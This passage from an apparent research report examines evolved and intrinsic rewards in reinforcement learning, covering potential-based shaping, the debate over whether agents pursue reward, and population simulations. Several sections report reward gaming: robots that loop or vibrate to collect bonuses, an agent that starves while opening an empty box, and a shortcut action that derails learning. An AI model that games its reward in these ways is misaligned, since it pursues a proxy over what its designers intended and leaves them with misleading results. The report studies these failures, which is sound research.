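The explorer in the corridor keeps exploring after it has found the food, even though it misses meals as a result. Visiting new squares is one of its secondary goals, but "secondary goal" here describes the reward function. When people speak of an agent's goals, they usually mean what the agent pursues and what it will give up to get it.

### A test for goals

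One undemanding standard comes from Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model*, which defines a motivation as a pattern in an AI system that favours whatever actions the system believes will lead to some result. The term is used only to predict the system's decisions, whatever mechanism produces them. Even a tendency to put a closing bracket after an opening one counts. By this standard, an agent that opens boxes only to get the food inside already has a motivation to open boxes.

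A separate goal requires more. Suppose someone permanently empties the boxes, leaves food elsewhere, and gives the agent plenty of time to learn about both changes, since any habit persists for a while after it stops being useful. If the agent still opens boxes when it could be eating, opening boxes is a goal in its own right.

| Why the agent opens boxes | While the boxes contain food | Long after the boxes are empty |
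|---|---|---|
| Learned means: it has found food in them | Opens them | Stops |
| Shaping term that favours open boxes | Opens them, perhaps learning sooner | Stops |
| Lasting reward for opening boxes | Opens them, which helps it to eat | Continues, if this brings more reward than eating elsewhere |

When a behavior is a learned means, the agent stops it because failures lower its value in the agent's table. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring later rewards, each failed attempt to eat from a box lowers the entry for eating there by a tenth of its current value. After 22 failures, less than a tenth of the original value is left.

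The bottom row covers two cases that are easy to confuse. In both, the same agent has the same reward function, which gives it a lasting reward for an activity. That activity is useful as long as the boxes contain food and stops being useful once they are empty.

The test works only on agents that keep learning. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that corrects it. An agent whose training has ended still acts, but is no longer corrected. It might keep opening empty boxes forever out of habit, even if it had only ever received the designer's reward. The grid agents learn throughout their lives, so the test works on them.

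### Bonuses that cancel out

Researchers developed shaping terms in response to bonuses that had produced unintended behaviour. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two well-known cases from the 1990s. A bicycle-riding robot rewarded for moving towards a goal learned to ride in small circles, so it collected the reward repeatedly without ever reaching the goal. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball stood next to it and vibrated, earning more reward with each touch.

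In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that makes such loops worthless. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential (Φ is the Greek letter phi). For the bicycle, the potential might be higher the closer the robot is to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then adds this amount to the reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The bicycle would gain reward on the half of the circle that leads towards the goal and lose reward on the other half. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F to any reward function leaves the optimal policies unchanged, however the world moves from one state to the next.

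Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short derivation. Over a life that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) with a plus sign and the second contributes the same amount with a minus sign, so the two cancel. The second and third brackets cancel in the same way at s₂, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this telescoping. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

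γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent's life never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks to zero. The second part depends only on where the agent starts, which its policy can't affect. So every policy's return changes by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. Jenner and colleagues compare this to moving against a force such as gravity, where the energy needed depends on the start and end points but not on the route.

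The first part matters when life ends after a fixed number of steps, because the agent can influence the state it ends in. The usual remedy, which Forbes and colleagues trace to a 2017 paper by Grzes, is to set the potential to zero at the last step. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead has a similar term left over at the end of every plan it considers. A shaping term can therefore guide a short-sighted planner throughout its life, but not an agent that learns or computes the full return.

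### How an agent learns a shaping term away

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents that go through the same experiences. One receives the shaping term in addition to the original reward. The other receives only the original reward, but its Q-table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

Suppose a box has a potential of 0.1 when open and 0 when closed, with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1. Both agents open the box, which brings no other reward. The agent with the shaping term receives 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099, so its entry for opening rises from 0 to 0.1 × 0.099 = 0.0099. The other agent receives nothing, but its entries for the open box start at 0.1, so its entry for opening also rises from 0 to 0.1 × [0 + 0.99 × 0.1] = 0.0099.

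Next, both agents wait and the box closes. The first agent loses 0.1 in reward for this, and its entry for waiting at the open box falls from 0 to about −0.009. The second agent's entry for the same action falls from 0.1 to about 0.091. The two entries are still 0.1 apart after the update.

Wiewiora proved that this always happens. Each experience changes both tables by the same amount, so the entries for a state s always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in s, so it can't affect which action looks best. The two agents therefore behave alike under nearly every rule that reinforcement learning uses for choosing actions, including the one the grid agents follow.

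A shaping term therefore has exactly the same effect as a set of starting values, which experience overwrites. Singh and colleagues and Niekum mean this when they write that an agent can "learn away" a shaping term. The first agent still receives 0.099 whenever the box opens and loses 0.1 whenever it closes, but these rewards and penalties don't affect its behavior in the long run.

The optimistic starting values in the world with boxes are a special case. If every state has a potential of 1 and γ is 0.99, then F is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at every step, so a flat penalty of 0.01 is a shaping term.

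The theorem gives no guarantee about learning speed. Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen potential can slow learning, because an agent whose value estimates start too low may take exponentially longer to first reach its goal as the number of states and actions grows. A shaping term can therefore influence behaviour throughout a short life, and an observer could easily mistake its effect for a goal.

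### Bonuses that do not cancel

A general evolved term is different because the agent's value table converges to values that include it. As the agent learns, its estimate of a box's value, including the term, becomes more accurate.

Jenner and colleagues describe a way to tell the two kinds of term apart. A shaping term must give the same discounted total for any two routes with the same start, end and number of steps. Suppose an agent stands beside a closed box that shuts one step after the agent opens it. The agent can open the box and let it shut, or do nothing for two steps, and either way it ends up beside a closed box. If opening the box adds a bonus of 0.1 and nothing else adds any reward, the totals are 0.1 and 0, so the bonus isn't a shaping term. The best reward from the experiment with boxes that stay empty for half a life fails the same test, because every opening leaves the hungry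 agent 0.04 better off than doing nothing.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. A designer who knows nothing about how the world works has to use a shaping term to be certain that a bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Jenner and colleagues show that this remains true if the designer knows that some moves are impossible, such as jumping across a grid, provided the agent might be able to choose among the remaining moves. Any other bonus changes which behaviour is best in some world with the same states and actions, under some designer's reward. The proof does not show how common such worlds are or how much fitness the agent would lose in them.

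Singh and colleagues consider it a defect, for their purposes, that the influence of shaping terms fades. If boxes stay empty for 10,000 steps, a shaping term for opening them would help only if its influence lasted until the food arrived. The bird with the hidden worm has a worse problem. The best plan under its faulty model keeps it in one corridor, so a term that leaves the best plan unchanged can't get it out. Singh and colleagues add that the intrinsic rewards psychologists describe last as long in an animal's life as the rewards for food.

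A designer can turn almost any bonus into a shaping term, as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's future actions. Forbes and colleagues do this for tasks that an agent repeats many times. As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains, their method lets the agent collect its bonuses as usual, then subtracts the total on the last step. In two small grid worlds, this kept agents from settling on an inferior policy, and in some cases they also learned faster. The method suits an evolved bonus less well. An agent that lives only once would receive the deduction too late to learn from it. If an agent did take the deduction into account, it would lose the lasting interest in boxes that made the search choose the bonus.

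### A box that is worth more than a meal

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for eating, and each meal takes 25 steps, including the walk to the food and back, so eating gives it 0.04 per step. An empty box next to the agent shuts by itself, so the agent can open it every second step. An evolved reward term gives 0.1 for each opening, or 0.05 per step.

| | Reward per step | Reward in 10,000 steps | Meals |
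|---|---|---|---|
| Only eating | 0.04 | 400 | 400 |
| Only opening the box | 0.05 | 500 | 0 |

An agent that lives long enough to learn both values will stay with the box. A trip to the food brings it a reward of 1, but it forgoes 12.5 openings, worth 1.25 in total. Staying is still better with discounting. With γ = 0.99, an agent that starts at the box has a return of about 3.5 if it only eats, about 4.7 if it eats once and then plays with the box, and about 5.0 if it only plays.

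This agent gets ten times as much reward for a meal as for opening the box, and it would eat if someone put food beside the box. It starves, by the designer's measure, because it can earn the reward for opening the box more often. The influence of a bonus therefore depends on how quickly the agent can earn it again, as well as on its size. With a bonus of 0.08, opening the box and eating would bring equal reward per step, and with a smaller bonus the agent would go and eat. Eating would also be better if the box took three steps to reopen, since a bonus of 0.1 would then bring only 0.033 per step.

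We can replace the bonus with the shaping term from Wiewiora's comparison, which uses a potential of 0.1 for the open box and 0 for the closed one. If γ is 1, opening the box brings 0.1 and closing it brings −0.1, so opening and then closing it brings a total of zero. If γ is 0.99, opening brings 0.099. Closing brings −0.1 one step later, which discounting reduces to −0.099, so the total is still zero. The agent might play with the box at first, but it will leave once it has learned the value of a meal.

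In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study reward functions that mix up what a person wants for its own sake with what the person wants only as a means. In their example, an agent that optimises such a reward function performs poorly on the person's true one, even when the mixture is slight. They consider rewards that a system learns from people, but an evolved bonus for opening boxes has the same structure, since it treats a means to food as an end.

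### Are the rewarded activities unrelated to the task?

The fitness function gives no credit for opening boxes or exploring, but in the worlds that the search used, both activities served the designer's goal indirectly. An agent in the boxes world had to open a box before it could eat, and a bird that never tried another corridor would have found hardly any worms. The search kept the rewards for these activities because of this indirect connection.

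A search that included the box beside the agent would have rejected the bonus of 0.1, because agents with it eat nothing. The search could select the bonus only in other worlds, such as one where boxes contain food and stay open for ten steps on average. There the bonus would add at most about 0.01 per step from any one box, and each opening would bring the agent closer to a meal. If the agent is then moved to a world where boxes are empty and shut quickly, the same bonus rewards something unrelated to the task. Whether opening boxes is related to the task therefore depends on the world the agent is in.

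There are two exceptions. First, the search selects rewards by their average fitness across the worlds tested, so a reward can win even if the activity it encourages is useless in some of them, as the bonus for new squares was in the open grid. Singh and colleagues therefore slightly overstate this when they write that the behaviour learned from an optimal reward has to be good in each environment. Second, the search doesn't select against a reward that makes no difference to fitness, such as the large number assigned to being thirsty after a meal in the hungry–thirsty world. Such a reward could become a goal later if the agent entered an environment where it could control the event.

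### A matter of degree

Singh and colleagues conclude from their experiments that no hard and fast feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Rewarded activities differ in how directly they lead to reproductive success. Sex leads to it more directly than childhood play does, but both only make it more likely. They argue that, strictly speaking, every primary reward is intrinsic, including the reward for food, because none rewards fitness itself.

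The learning rule supports part of this view. Q-learning puts the 0.2 for a half-open box and the 0.7 for a meal into the same term of its formula, and its table doesn't record which one counts towards fitness. If doing something for its own sake means doing it for a reward that doesn't come from learning, then eating qualifies as well as opening boxes.

The position on the scale also depends on what the designer counts as fitness. Singh and colleagues say that their fitness function could just as well have counted births. If it had, eating would have been a secondary goal, and opening a box would have been one step further removed from fitness.

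But in the boxes world, unlike in nature, fitness is by definition the number of meals, so eating sits at the very end of the scale. A reward for meals alone can't lead an agent away from the designer's measure in the long run, although it may teach the agent too slowly. Every other reward on the scale can do so if its link to meals breaks. For a designer, this makes a reward for meals different in kind from the others. Distance along the scale is a poor guide to the danger, because opening a box comes only one step before eating, yet the agent beside the empty box never eats.

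### Does an agent pursue its reward?

This report has so far used the reward function as a guide to what an agent pursues. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes this for neural networks trained with methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly. He argues that such agents will not come to care mainly about the reward signal. By his test, an agent that cared mainly about reward would rather get it without completing its task than complete the task without it.

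Turner gives the example of an AI system whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the action, and those were about rubbish and bins. If the system later works out what the button does, it will have no particular reason to press it, because it has never acted to get the button pressed.

This argument doesn't rule out evolved secondary goals, because saying that an agent has the goal of opening boxes is a claim about boxes, not about the number it receives for opening them. If Turner is right, a lasting bonus for opening boxes is more likely to produce an agent that seeks boxes than one that seeks reward.

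His second, more awkward argument is that reward is a tool that shapes how an agent makes decisions, not an expression of how good an outcome is. The result depends on everything that regularly accompanies the reward. If the goal in a training world is also the only red object, training for reward favours agents that go to red objects just as much as agents that go to the goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a famous case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right. A network with a bonus for opening boxes might likewise learn to go to corners, if the boxes are always there.

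Much of this doesn't apply to the agents in the small worlds. Turner accepts guarantees like the one for Q-learning, but considers their conditions, such as trying every action, unrealistic outside simple settings, and a grid is a simple setting. If one of its squares had a lever that gave a reward of 1 at every pull, a Q-learning agent that pulled it a few times by accident would soon do nothing else, and by Turner's test it would count as pursuing reward. The bird calculates every plan from its reward function. The reward function is a good guide to what these agents pursue, as far as their models and experience allow.

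For neural networks the question is open, and people replying to Turner's essay disagree about it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects a network that understands its situation to do better in training if it picks actions by the reward they will bring, so training should gradually favour that way of choosing. He thinks an agent will learn to care about the task instead only if reward and task completion coincide perfectly in practice. Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, replies that if the two go together in an agent's early experience, it may come to want either or both. If it wants the task and is clever enough, it may then avoid experiences that would teach it to want reward. He would soften Turner's claim to say that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Lukas Finnveden adds that Byrnes's scenario is less plausible if reward always differs a little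 from every other target, since the agent then keeps meeting cases where aiming at reward works slightly better.

Chris van Merwijk thinks the dispute is partly about words, because one can call reward an objective and still agree that it affects behaviour only by reinforcing what the network already does. By contrast, the writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to the post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, which asks for proofs or experiments to settle the matter.

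An evolved bonus in a simulated world meets Christiano's condition. The program gives the bonus only when a box opens, so an agent that seeks the bonus and an agent that seeks open boxes will act alike unless one finds another way to get the bonus. Turner's red object is the harder problem, because the reward function doesn't determine whether a network has learned to seek boxes, corners or the food that used to follow. To find out, an experimenter has to put a box in the middle of the room and see where the agent goes.

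## Evolved rewards in populations and neural-network agents

The small worlds held one agent at a time, and the experimenters could count how often it ate. In larger simulations, agents learn with neural networks, compete with or help one another, and sometimes live, breed and die without anyone scoring them. Evolved rewards still help in many of these settings, but it is harder to tell whether they create secondary goals, because a high score may only mean that the agent learned faster. Better evidence comes from the evolved reward function itself, or from cases where agents with the designer's reward do badly no matter how long they train.

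### Inherited evaluations in an artificial world

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in, and walls. Agents with enough energy reproduce, and those that run out of energy or health die; there is no fitness function.

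Each agent inherits two small neural networks. The action network turns what the agent senses into a move, and learning changes this network throughout the agent's life. The evaluation network acts as a reward function, turning the same inputs into a single number for how good the situation is. It never changes after birth.

The original description omits many settings, such as the learning rates. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and published their code. In their version, the reward for a move is the change in evaluation that follows it:

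r = E(situation now) − E(situation before)

If the evaluation rises after a move, the agent becomes more likely to repeat that move in similar situations, and if it falls, less likely. Suppose an evaluation network gives plants a weight of 0.6 and adds up its weighted inputs. The agent can see four squares in each direction. A plant four squares away produces an input of 0.5, and a plant three squares away produces 0.67. A step towards the plant therefore raises the evaluation by about 0.1, so the agent can learn to approach plants before it has eaten one.

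This reward has the form of a shaping term with γ = 1. For an agent that adds up its future rewards, the gains and losses around any loop would cancel. But these agents learn from each change as it happens, without adding up later rewards, so an inherited liking for plants or trees can guide them for their whole lives.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent. A trial ended when the whole population had died or after 2,000 steps.

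| Neural-network agents | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Agents with both learning and evolution survived longest, which agrees with Ackley and Littman's original finding. But they lasted only about 60 steps longer than agents with learning alone, and agents that evolved without learning did worse than a random walk. The trials may have been too short for selection to have much effect. About an eighth of the populations with both learning and evolution were still alive when the trials ended, so the table understates how long they could have lasted.

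The agents' design made a bigger difference. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of if-then rules, mean survival rose to 1,277 steps for agents that learned and evolved, and to 1,149 for agents that only learned. Even the rule-based agents that only learned survived longer on average than the neural-network agents that also evolved.

These survival times are weak evidence about rewards. Evolved agents inherit their initial behaviour as well as their evaluation networks, so either could explain the extra 60 steps. Survival times also don't show which situations the evaluation networks evolved to rate highly, so they are not evidence that the agents have a secondary goal.

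An agent's inherited behavior can also stop matching its inherited evaluations. An agent born with a strong tendency to flee carnivores rarely gets close to one, so it hardly matters if its evaluation network rates them highly. Selection then does little to keep the evaluation accurate, and mutations can spoil it. The error would affect behavior only if the tendency to flee weakened, or if the agent had enough experience with carnivores to learn from the bad evaluation. Such an error would take many generations to build up, but Ackley and Littman did follow one well-adapted population far beyond their original time limit to test its long-term stability.

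In a simulation by Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), evolution alone led to extinction, while learning kept poorly adapted agents alive and so hid their faults from selection. Learning also worked against evolution at first, because the agents' reward depended on energy and they lost interest in mating. A separate reward for every mating solved this problem. It was added by hand, so it isn't evidence that a search would find such a reward, but it does show why one might be useful, since an agent can be good at staying alive and still leave no descendants.

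In work published in 2007, Massimiliano Schembri, Marco Mirolli and Gianluca Baldassarre divided a simulated robot's life into childhood and adulthood. In childhood, evolved neural networks rewarded the robot as it learned basic skills. In adulthood, it learned to combine these skills in tasks with an external reward. Selection was based only on adult performance. The robot's childhood resembles the practice of the agents that opened empty boxes before any food arrived, but its evolved rewards operated only in childhood. The design therefore tests whether evolved rewards can prepare a robot for later learning, which does not require a lifelong goal.

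### Payoffs for events in a game

In a 2019 paper, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind evolved rewards for agents that play capture the flag. Two teams in a three-dimensional maze try to steal each other's flags, and each agent sees only an image of what is in front of it. The result of a match comes long after most of the moves that led to it, so an agent rewarded only for winning would learn slowly. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own rewards for events in the game, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The agents learned from these rewards, while selection favoured agents that won matches.

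This method is called population-based training. Many agents train at the same time, and the search replaces weak agents with altered copies of strong ones. Each copy receives the strong agent's neural network along with its payoffs, so it continues from what that agent had learned. In the searches described earlier, every test of a reward function began with an untrained agent. Copying the network saves a great deal of training, but it makes the payoffs harder to judge because an agent may win with new payoffs by using skills it learned under the old ones.

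Copying also lets the payoffs change during training. Population-based training can find a large bonus that helps agents early on, then reduce it as they improve. The final payoffs may therefore be quite different from those the agents had when they learned most of what they know.

The trained agents beat strong human players, but this doesn't show how much the evolved payoffs contributed, because it compares complete systems. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work of this kind as providing a denser reward signal, which would make it mainly an aid to learning. That seems right for the win rate. But a payoff for tagging is not a shaping term, because the agent can collect it repeatedly and never has to give it back. By the definition used for the small worlds, tagging is a secondary goal in the agent's reward function.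 To find out whether the network also pursues tagging as a goal, an experimenter would have to make tagging useless for winning and give the agent time to adapt.

A search can also produce rewards that have no obvious connection to the goal. In the 2021 experiments with Pong, evolution searched for reward signals that would teach agents to win, lose or cooperate, without using the game's score as the reward. Agents learned all three, and a person would probably not have chosen some of the successful rewards. The rules of Pong stayed the same, so the differences between these rewards came from the search's target and from chance. But the rewards were assigned to particular time steps rather than to recognisable activities, so they are better evidence that strange rewards can teach an agent than that the agent acquires a secondary goal.

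The search for better rewards can also use methods other than evolution. Zheng, Oh and colleagues used gradients to learn a reward that can take account of the agent's whole life. In one of their tasks, the agent has to find an invisible goal, which stays in one place during the agent's life but may move for the next agent. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go back there. This kind of temporary bonus would have worked best in the corridor. Exploring is a secondary goal in this task too, but only until the agent finds the invisible goal.

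### When another agent's apple is rewarding

The experiments by Wang and colleagues give another reason to change an agent's reward. In the small worlds, an agent needed extra rewards because it learned slowly, planned badly or had a faulty model. In a group, even excellent learners can do badly if each one pursues only its own reward.

Wang and colleagues used two grid games, each played by five agents for 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, agents earn 1 for every apple they collect. Apples grow only while a distant reservoir is fairly clean, and it steadily fills with waste. Someone has to leave the apples to clean it, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and stop growing back once a patch is empty. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group gets more if everyone holds back. Agents in both games can also tag each other. The tagger loses 1 and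 the tagged agent loses 50, so tagging can serve as a punishment.

An agent's total reward is what it earns in the game plus an evolved term. A small neural network called the reward network calculates this term from the recent earnings of all five agents. For each agent j, it receives a fading record

eⱼ(now) = 0.975 · eⱼ(one step ago) + reward just earned by j

When an agent picks an apple, its record goes up by 1, and half of that is left after 27 steps. Because the record fades slowly, even a small weight on it can matter. Suppose the reward network gives an agent 0.1 for every unit in another agent's record. One apple picked by the other agent then brings a reward of 0.1 now, 0.0975 on the next step, and so on. With the agents' discount factor of 0.99, these rewards add up to about 2.9, nearly three times the game's own reward for picking an apple.

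The reward network has only two hidden units, and evolution sets its 14 parameters. A separate, much larger policy network controls each agent's behaviour and learns from the total reward. A population of 50 policy networks trains in 500 copies of the game at once.

Wang and colleagues varied how they selected the reward networks and which agents played together. In some runs, each agent had its own reward network, and selection depended on that agent's earnings in the game. In others, all five players in a game used the same reward network, and selection depended on the group's total earnings. They also compared random groups with groups of similarly cooperative agents. They measured cooperativeness in Cleanup by how long an agent had spent cleaning, and in Harvest by how far its earnings fell below the group's average.

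| Reward network | Groups | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Similarly cooperative | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Similarly cooperative | Very good | Very good |
| Shared by the group | Random | Very good | Very good |

The numbers are the group's total reward. In Harvest, the group scores 400 when everyone picks as fast as possible. The shared reward networks did as well as a reward for fairness that some of the same researchers had earlier designed by hand, drawing on behavioural economics.

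An example with invented numbers shows why selection mattered so much. Suppose an agent that cleans picks 15 fewer apples but makes 50 more grow, and each of the five agents gets 10 of those. The cleaner loses 5 apples overall, and the other four gain 10 each. If groups are random and selection is based on each agent's own apples, a reward that makes an agent clean will tend to die out, because the agents without it benefit more from the cleaning.

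If all five agents in a group clean, each gives up 15 apples but gets 10 from every cleaner, including itself, for a net gain of 35. Grouping agents by cooperativeness makes this more likely, because cleaners mostly meet other cleaners. A shared reward network has the same effect even in random groups, because all five agents have the same reason to clean. Selection of the network then depends on the group's total apples. The experiment introduced the shared network and the group total together, so it can't show whether either would be enough alone.

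Grouping similar agents had no effect without a reward network. Cleaners would have benefited from being grouped together, but the agents learned only from their own apples, so they had no reason to start cleaning. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of an evolved reward partly to its timing. The harm from selfish behaviour may appear hundreds of steps later, when the apples run out. Selection depends on results from the whole game, and the evolved reward turns those results into feedback that an agent can learn from within a few steps.

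Keeping policy and reward networks in separate populations also helps with credit assignment. Each reward network is paired with many different policy networks, so it gains little from a lucky pairing with one that is already good. Selection still favors selfish policy networks, because the search copies the ones whose own agents earn the most.

### Different games, different social rewards

The evolved networks differed between the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two hidden units had almost no influence on the result. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a simple reward for other agents' success. In Harvest, both units had large weights with opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that this more complicated reward was needed to stop other agents from picking too much.

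To see how two opposite weights can do this, let S be the sum of all five records and suppose the evolved term is

S − 2 · max(0, S − 10)

| Recent apples, S | Evolved term |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but a network with two hidden units can calculate this term. It is highest when S is 10, which happens if the group picks one apple every four steps. If the group picks faster, the agents get less of this reward, even though the game gives a reward for every apple.

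Whether these rewards create secondary goals depends on whose apples count toward fitness. For the shared reward networks, fitness is the group's total, so another agent's apple counts as much as one's own. A reward for that apple brings the agent's reward closer to the fitness function, so it is not strictly a secondary goal. The same reward is a secondary goal if the network belongs to a single agent and is selected only on that agent's apples, as in the groups of similarly cooperative agents. A reward for holding back in Harvest would be a secondary goal under either kind of selection, because leaving an apple on the tree does not itself add to fitness.

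The evolved reward seems to do more than speed up learning. Agents without a reward network levelled off at 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, and there is no sign that further training would have helped. In Harvest, they had already learned to pick quickly, which is what they were rewarded for. The earlier result that an unlimited agent needs no evolved reward doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the designer's reward leads such an agent to the highest fitness.

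The evidence is limited because the reported uncertainty covers differences between agents in a population, not between independent repetitions of the whole search. Another limit is that the agents know exactly how much reward every other agent gets. Wang and colleagues assumed this to set aside the question of signal quality, and they suggest replacing it with something more like a smile or a frown, which agents might misread or fake.

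They also tested a version in which the reward network receives what each agent expects to earn instead of what it has recently earned. With a shared network, this version still did better than having no reward network, but it was generally less successful and less stable than the version based on past earnings. This is probably because agents first have to learn what to expect, and until then the reward network receives little useful information.

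### Food and movement without a fitness score

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, removed the central score altogether. Their agents are discs that push themselves around a walled area with two motors. Each item of food adds one unit of energy. Staying alive uses energy at every step, and moving uses more, so an agent has to eat about once every 500 to 1,000 steps. The probability of dying rises with age and with lack of energy, and the probability of having a child rises with energy. A child receives 40 per cent of its parent's energy and a slightly altered copy of its parent's reward function:

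r = w_food · (food eaten) + 0.01 · w_act · (strength of movement)

The child's policy network starts from random weights and learns how to get the reward with PPO. The two weights w_food and w_act start close to zero, can range from −10 to 10, and stay fixed during an agent's life. Each simulation lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, with a population of around 130 to 150.

Kanagawa and Doya expected selection to produce a positive weight for food and a negative one for movement, roughly corresponding to pleasure and fatigue. The food weight was positive for almost all of the last 5,000 agents in all five runs, and usually above 4. The movement weight was slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two.

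A positive movement weight rewards the agent for moving, even though moving uses up energy, and this reward can easily outweigh the reward for food. If the movement and food weights are both 5 and a typical movement has a strength of 1, moving brings a reward of 0.05 at every step. Agents in this world eat about once in a thousand steps, so food brings an average of 0.005 per step, a tenth as much. These populations still survived, presumably because a disc that keeps moving runs into food.

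Kanagawa and Doya suggest that the reward for movement helps newborn agents, which have no other reason to move until they have eaten something. It may hinder older agents that already know how to find food. This is the same trade-off as in the corridor, except that no one chose how long the agents lived, and they could not turn the reward off as they grew older.

Movement is the clearest secondary goal in these experiments, but it is less clear that selection favoured it. Random mutation also makes the weights drift, and over enough generations they can reach either end of the range by chance. If the sign of each weight were a coin toss, the food weight would be positive in all five runs only once in 32 times, while two positive movement weights out of five would be about what we would expect. The movement reward may have helped young agents, as Kanagawa and Doya think, or it may have done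 too little harm for selection to remove it.

They repeated the simulation in worlds of different sizes and with food in different places.

| World | Average lifetime in steps | Food eaten per step | Evolved weight on food | Evolved weight on movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,310 | 0.001 | Strongly positive | Positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Larger | 5,718 | 0.0008 | Positive | Either sign, slightly lower |
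| Smaller | 120,668 | 0.0045 | Slightly positive | No clear pattern |
| Food around the centre | 74,318 | 0.0039 | Little change | Little change |
| Food that moves between corners | 6,794 | 0.00096 | Similar to standard | Mostly negative in all five runs |

When the food moved from corner to corner, life was about as hard as in the standard world, but the movement weight was mostly negative in every run. This is better evidence of selection than the split result in the standard world. Kanagawa and Doya argue that agents depend more on learning and less on luck when the food moves, so a reward that saves energy becomes more useful.

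In the two easy worlds, the rewards hardly evolved. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weaker selection, since agents that find food everywhere don't need a good reward function. Longer lives may also have contributed. Agents in the smaller world lived about 19 times as long as those in the standard world. If the population stayed level, far fewer agents were born in the same ten million steps, so selection had fewer reward functions to act on.

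### A taste for poison

Kanagawa and Doya then added a second kind of food with its own evolved weight. In one world, this food was poor, providing only 0.2 units of energy. The weight for normal food became strongly positive as before, but the weight for poor food varied from mainly negative to positive. A dislike of poor food may be useful if it makes agents look for better food.

In another world the second food was poisonous and took energy away. Agents could tell it apart from normal food, but in most runs they still evolved a lasting positive reward weight for eating it, which was lower than the weight for normal food.

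Eating the poison probably did only modest harm. There were at most 40 items of poison and 120 of normal food. An agent that ate them in these proportions would gain three units of energy from three normal items and lose 0.4 or 0.6 from one item of poison (Kanagawa and Doya give both figures). It would therefore gain 13 to 20 per cent less energy than an agent that ate the same food and no poison. That disadvantage was evidently too small to remove the taste for poison during the runs, though the taste might have disappeared in longer ones.

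The reward for poison is more troubling than the harmless reward for being thirsty after a meal in the hungry–thirsty world, because agents could act on the poison reward whenever they found poison. An exhaustive search that scored every reward function over many lives would probably have rejected it. Birth and death are a much noisier test of a reward function, because a lucky agent with a bad reward can leave more children than an unlucky one with a good reward.

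Even without a fitness score, the designer still influences which rewards evolve. Kanagawa and Doya had to set the agents' energy use low enough to keep the population alive. When agents used 50 per cent more energy just to stay alive, three out of ten populations died out within about a million steps, and when they used twice the standard amount, nine did. When movement used twice the standard energy, all ten died out. The rewards that evolved suited a world mild enough for untrained newborn agents to survive.

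### Rewards that change during life

In all the simulations with birth and death described so far, an agent keeps the reward function it was born with. If its world changes, it can learn new behaviour, but only selection over later generations can change what it is rewarded for. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2025, Bailey (2024) instead uses an algorithm called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation) to adjust the rewards as the simulation runs.

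Bailey tested RULE on a population in a simplified ecosystem, where changes threatened the population's survival and required very different behaviour. The population gave up a behaviour that was rewarded at the start but turned out to be harmful. With a fixed reward function, agents might have kept doing it, like the agent that starves beside an empty box.

This result concerns only how a population can lose a secondary goal. The ability to change rewards could also be harmful in other worlds. The agents that opened empty boxes for 10,000 steps got nothing useful from them in that time, so a rule that quickly dropped unhelpful rewards might have made them stop. When the food arrived, they would still have had to learn how to open boxes.

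## Evolved rewards outside the conditions of their selection

A search keeps the reward that works best in the environments it tests, but that reward may not work as well in others. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, a preprint of November 2026, Chase Metoyer searched for a reward on two tasks, tried the winning reward on a third, and then gave agents an action that earned the reward without progress on the task. The reward helped on the third task, but the new action stopped most agents from learning. Metoyer published the predictions and statistical tests before the search began, which makes the main results more credible than is usual for a single-author preprint.

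### Four needs and a drive

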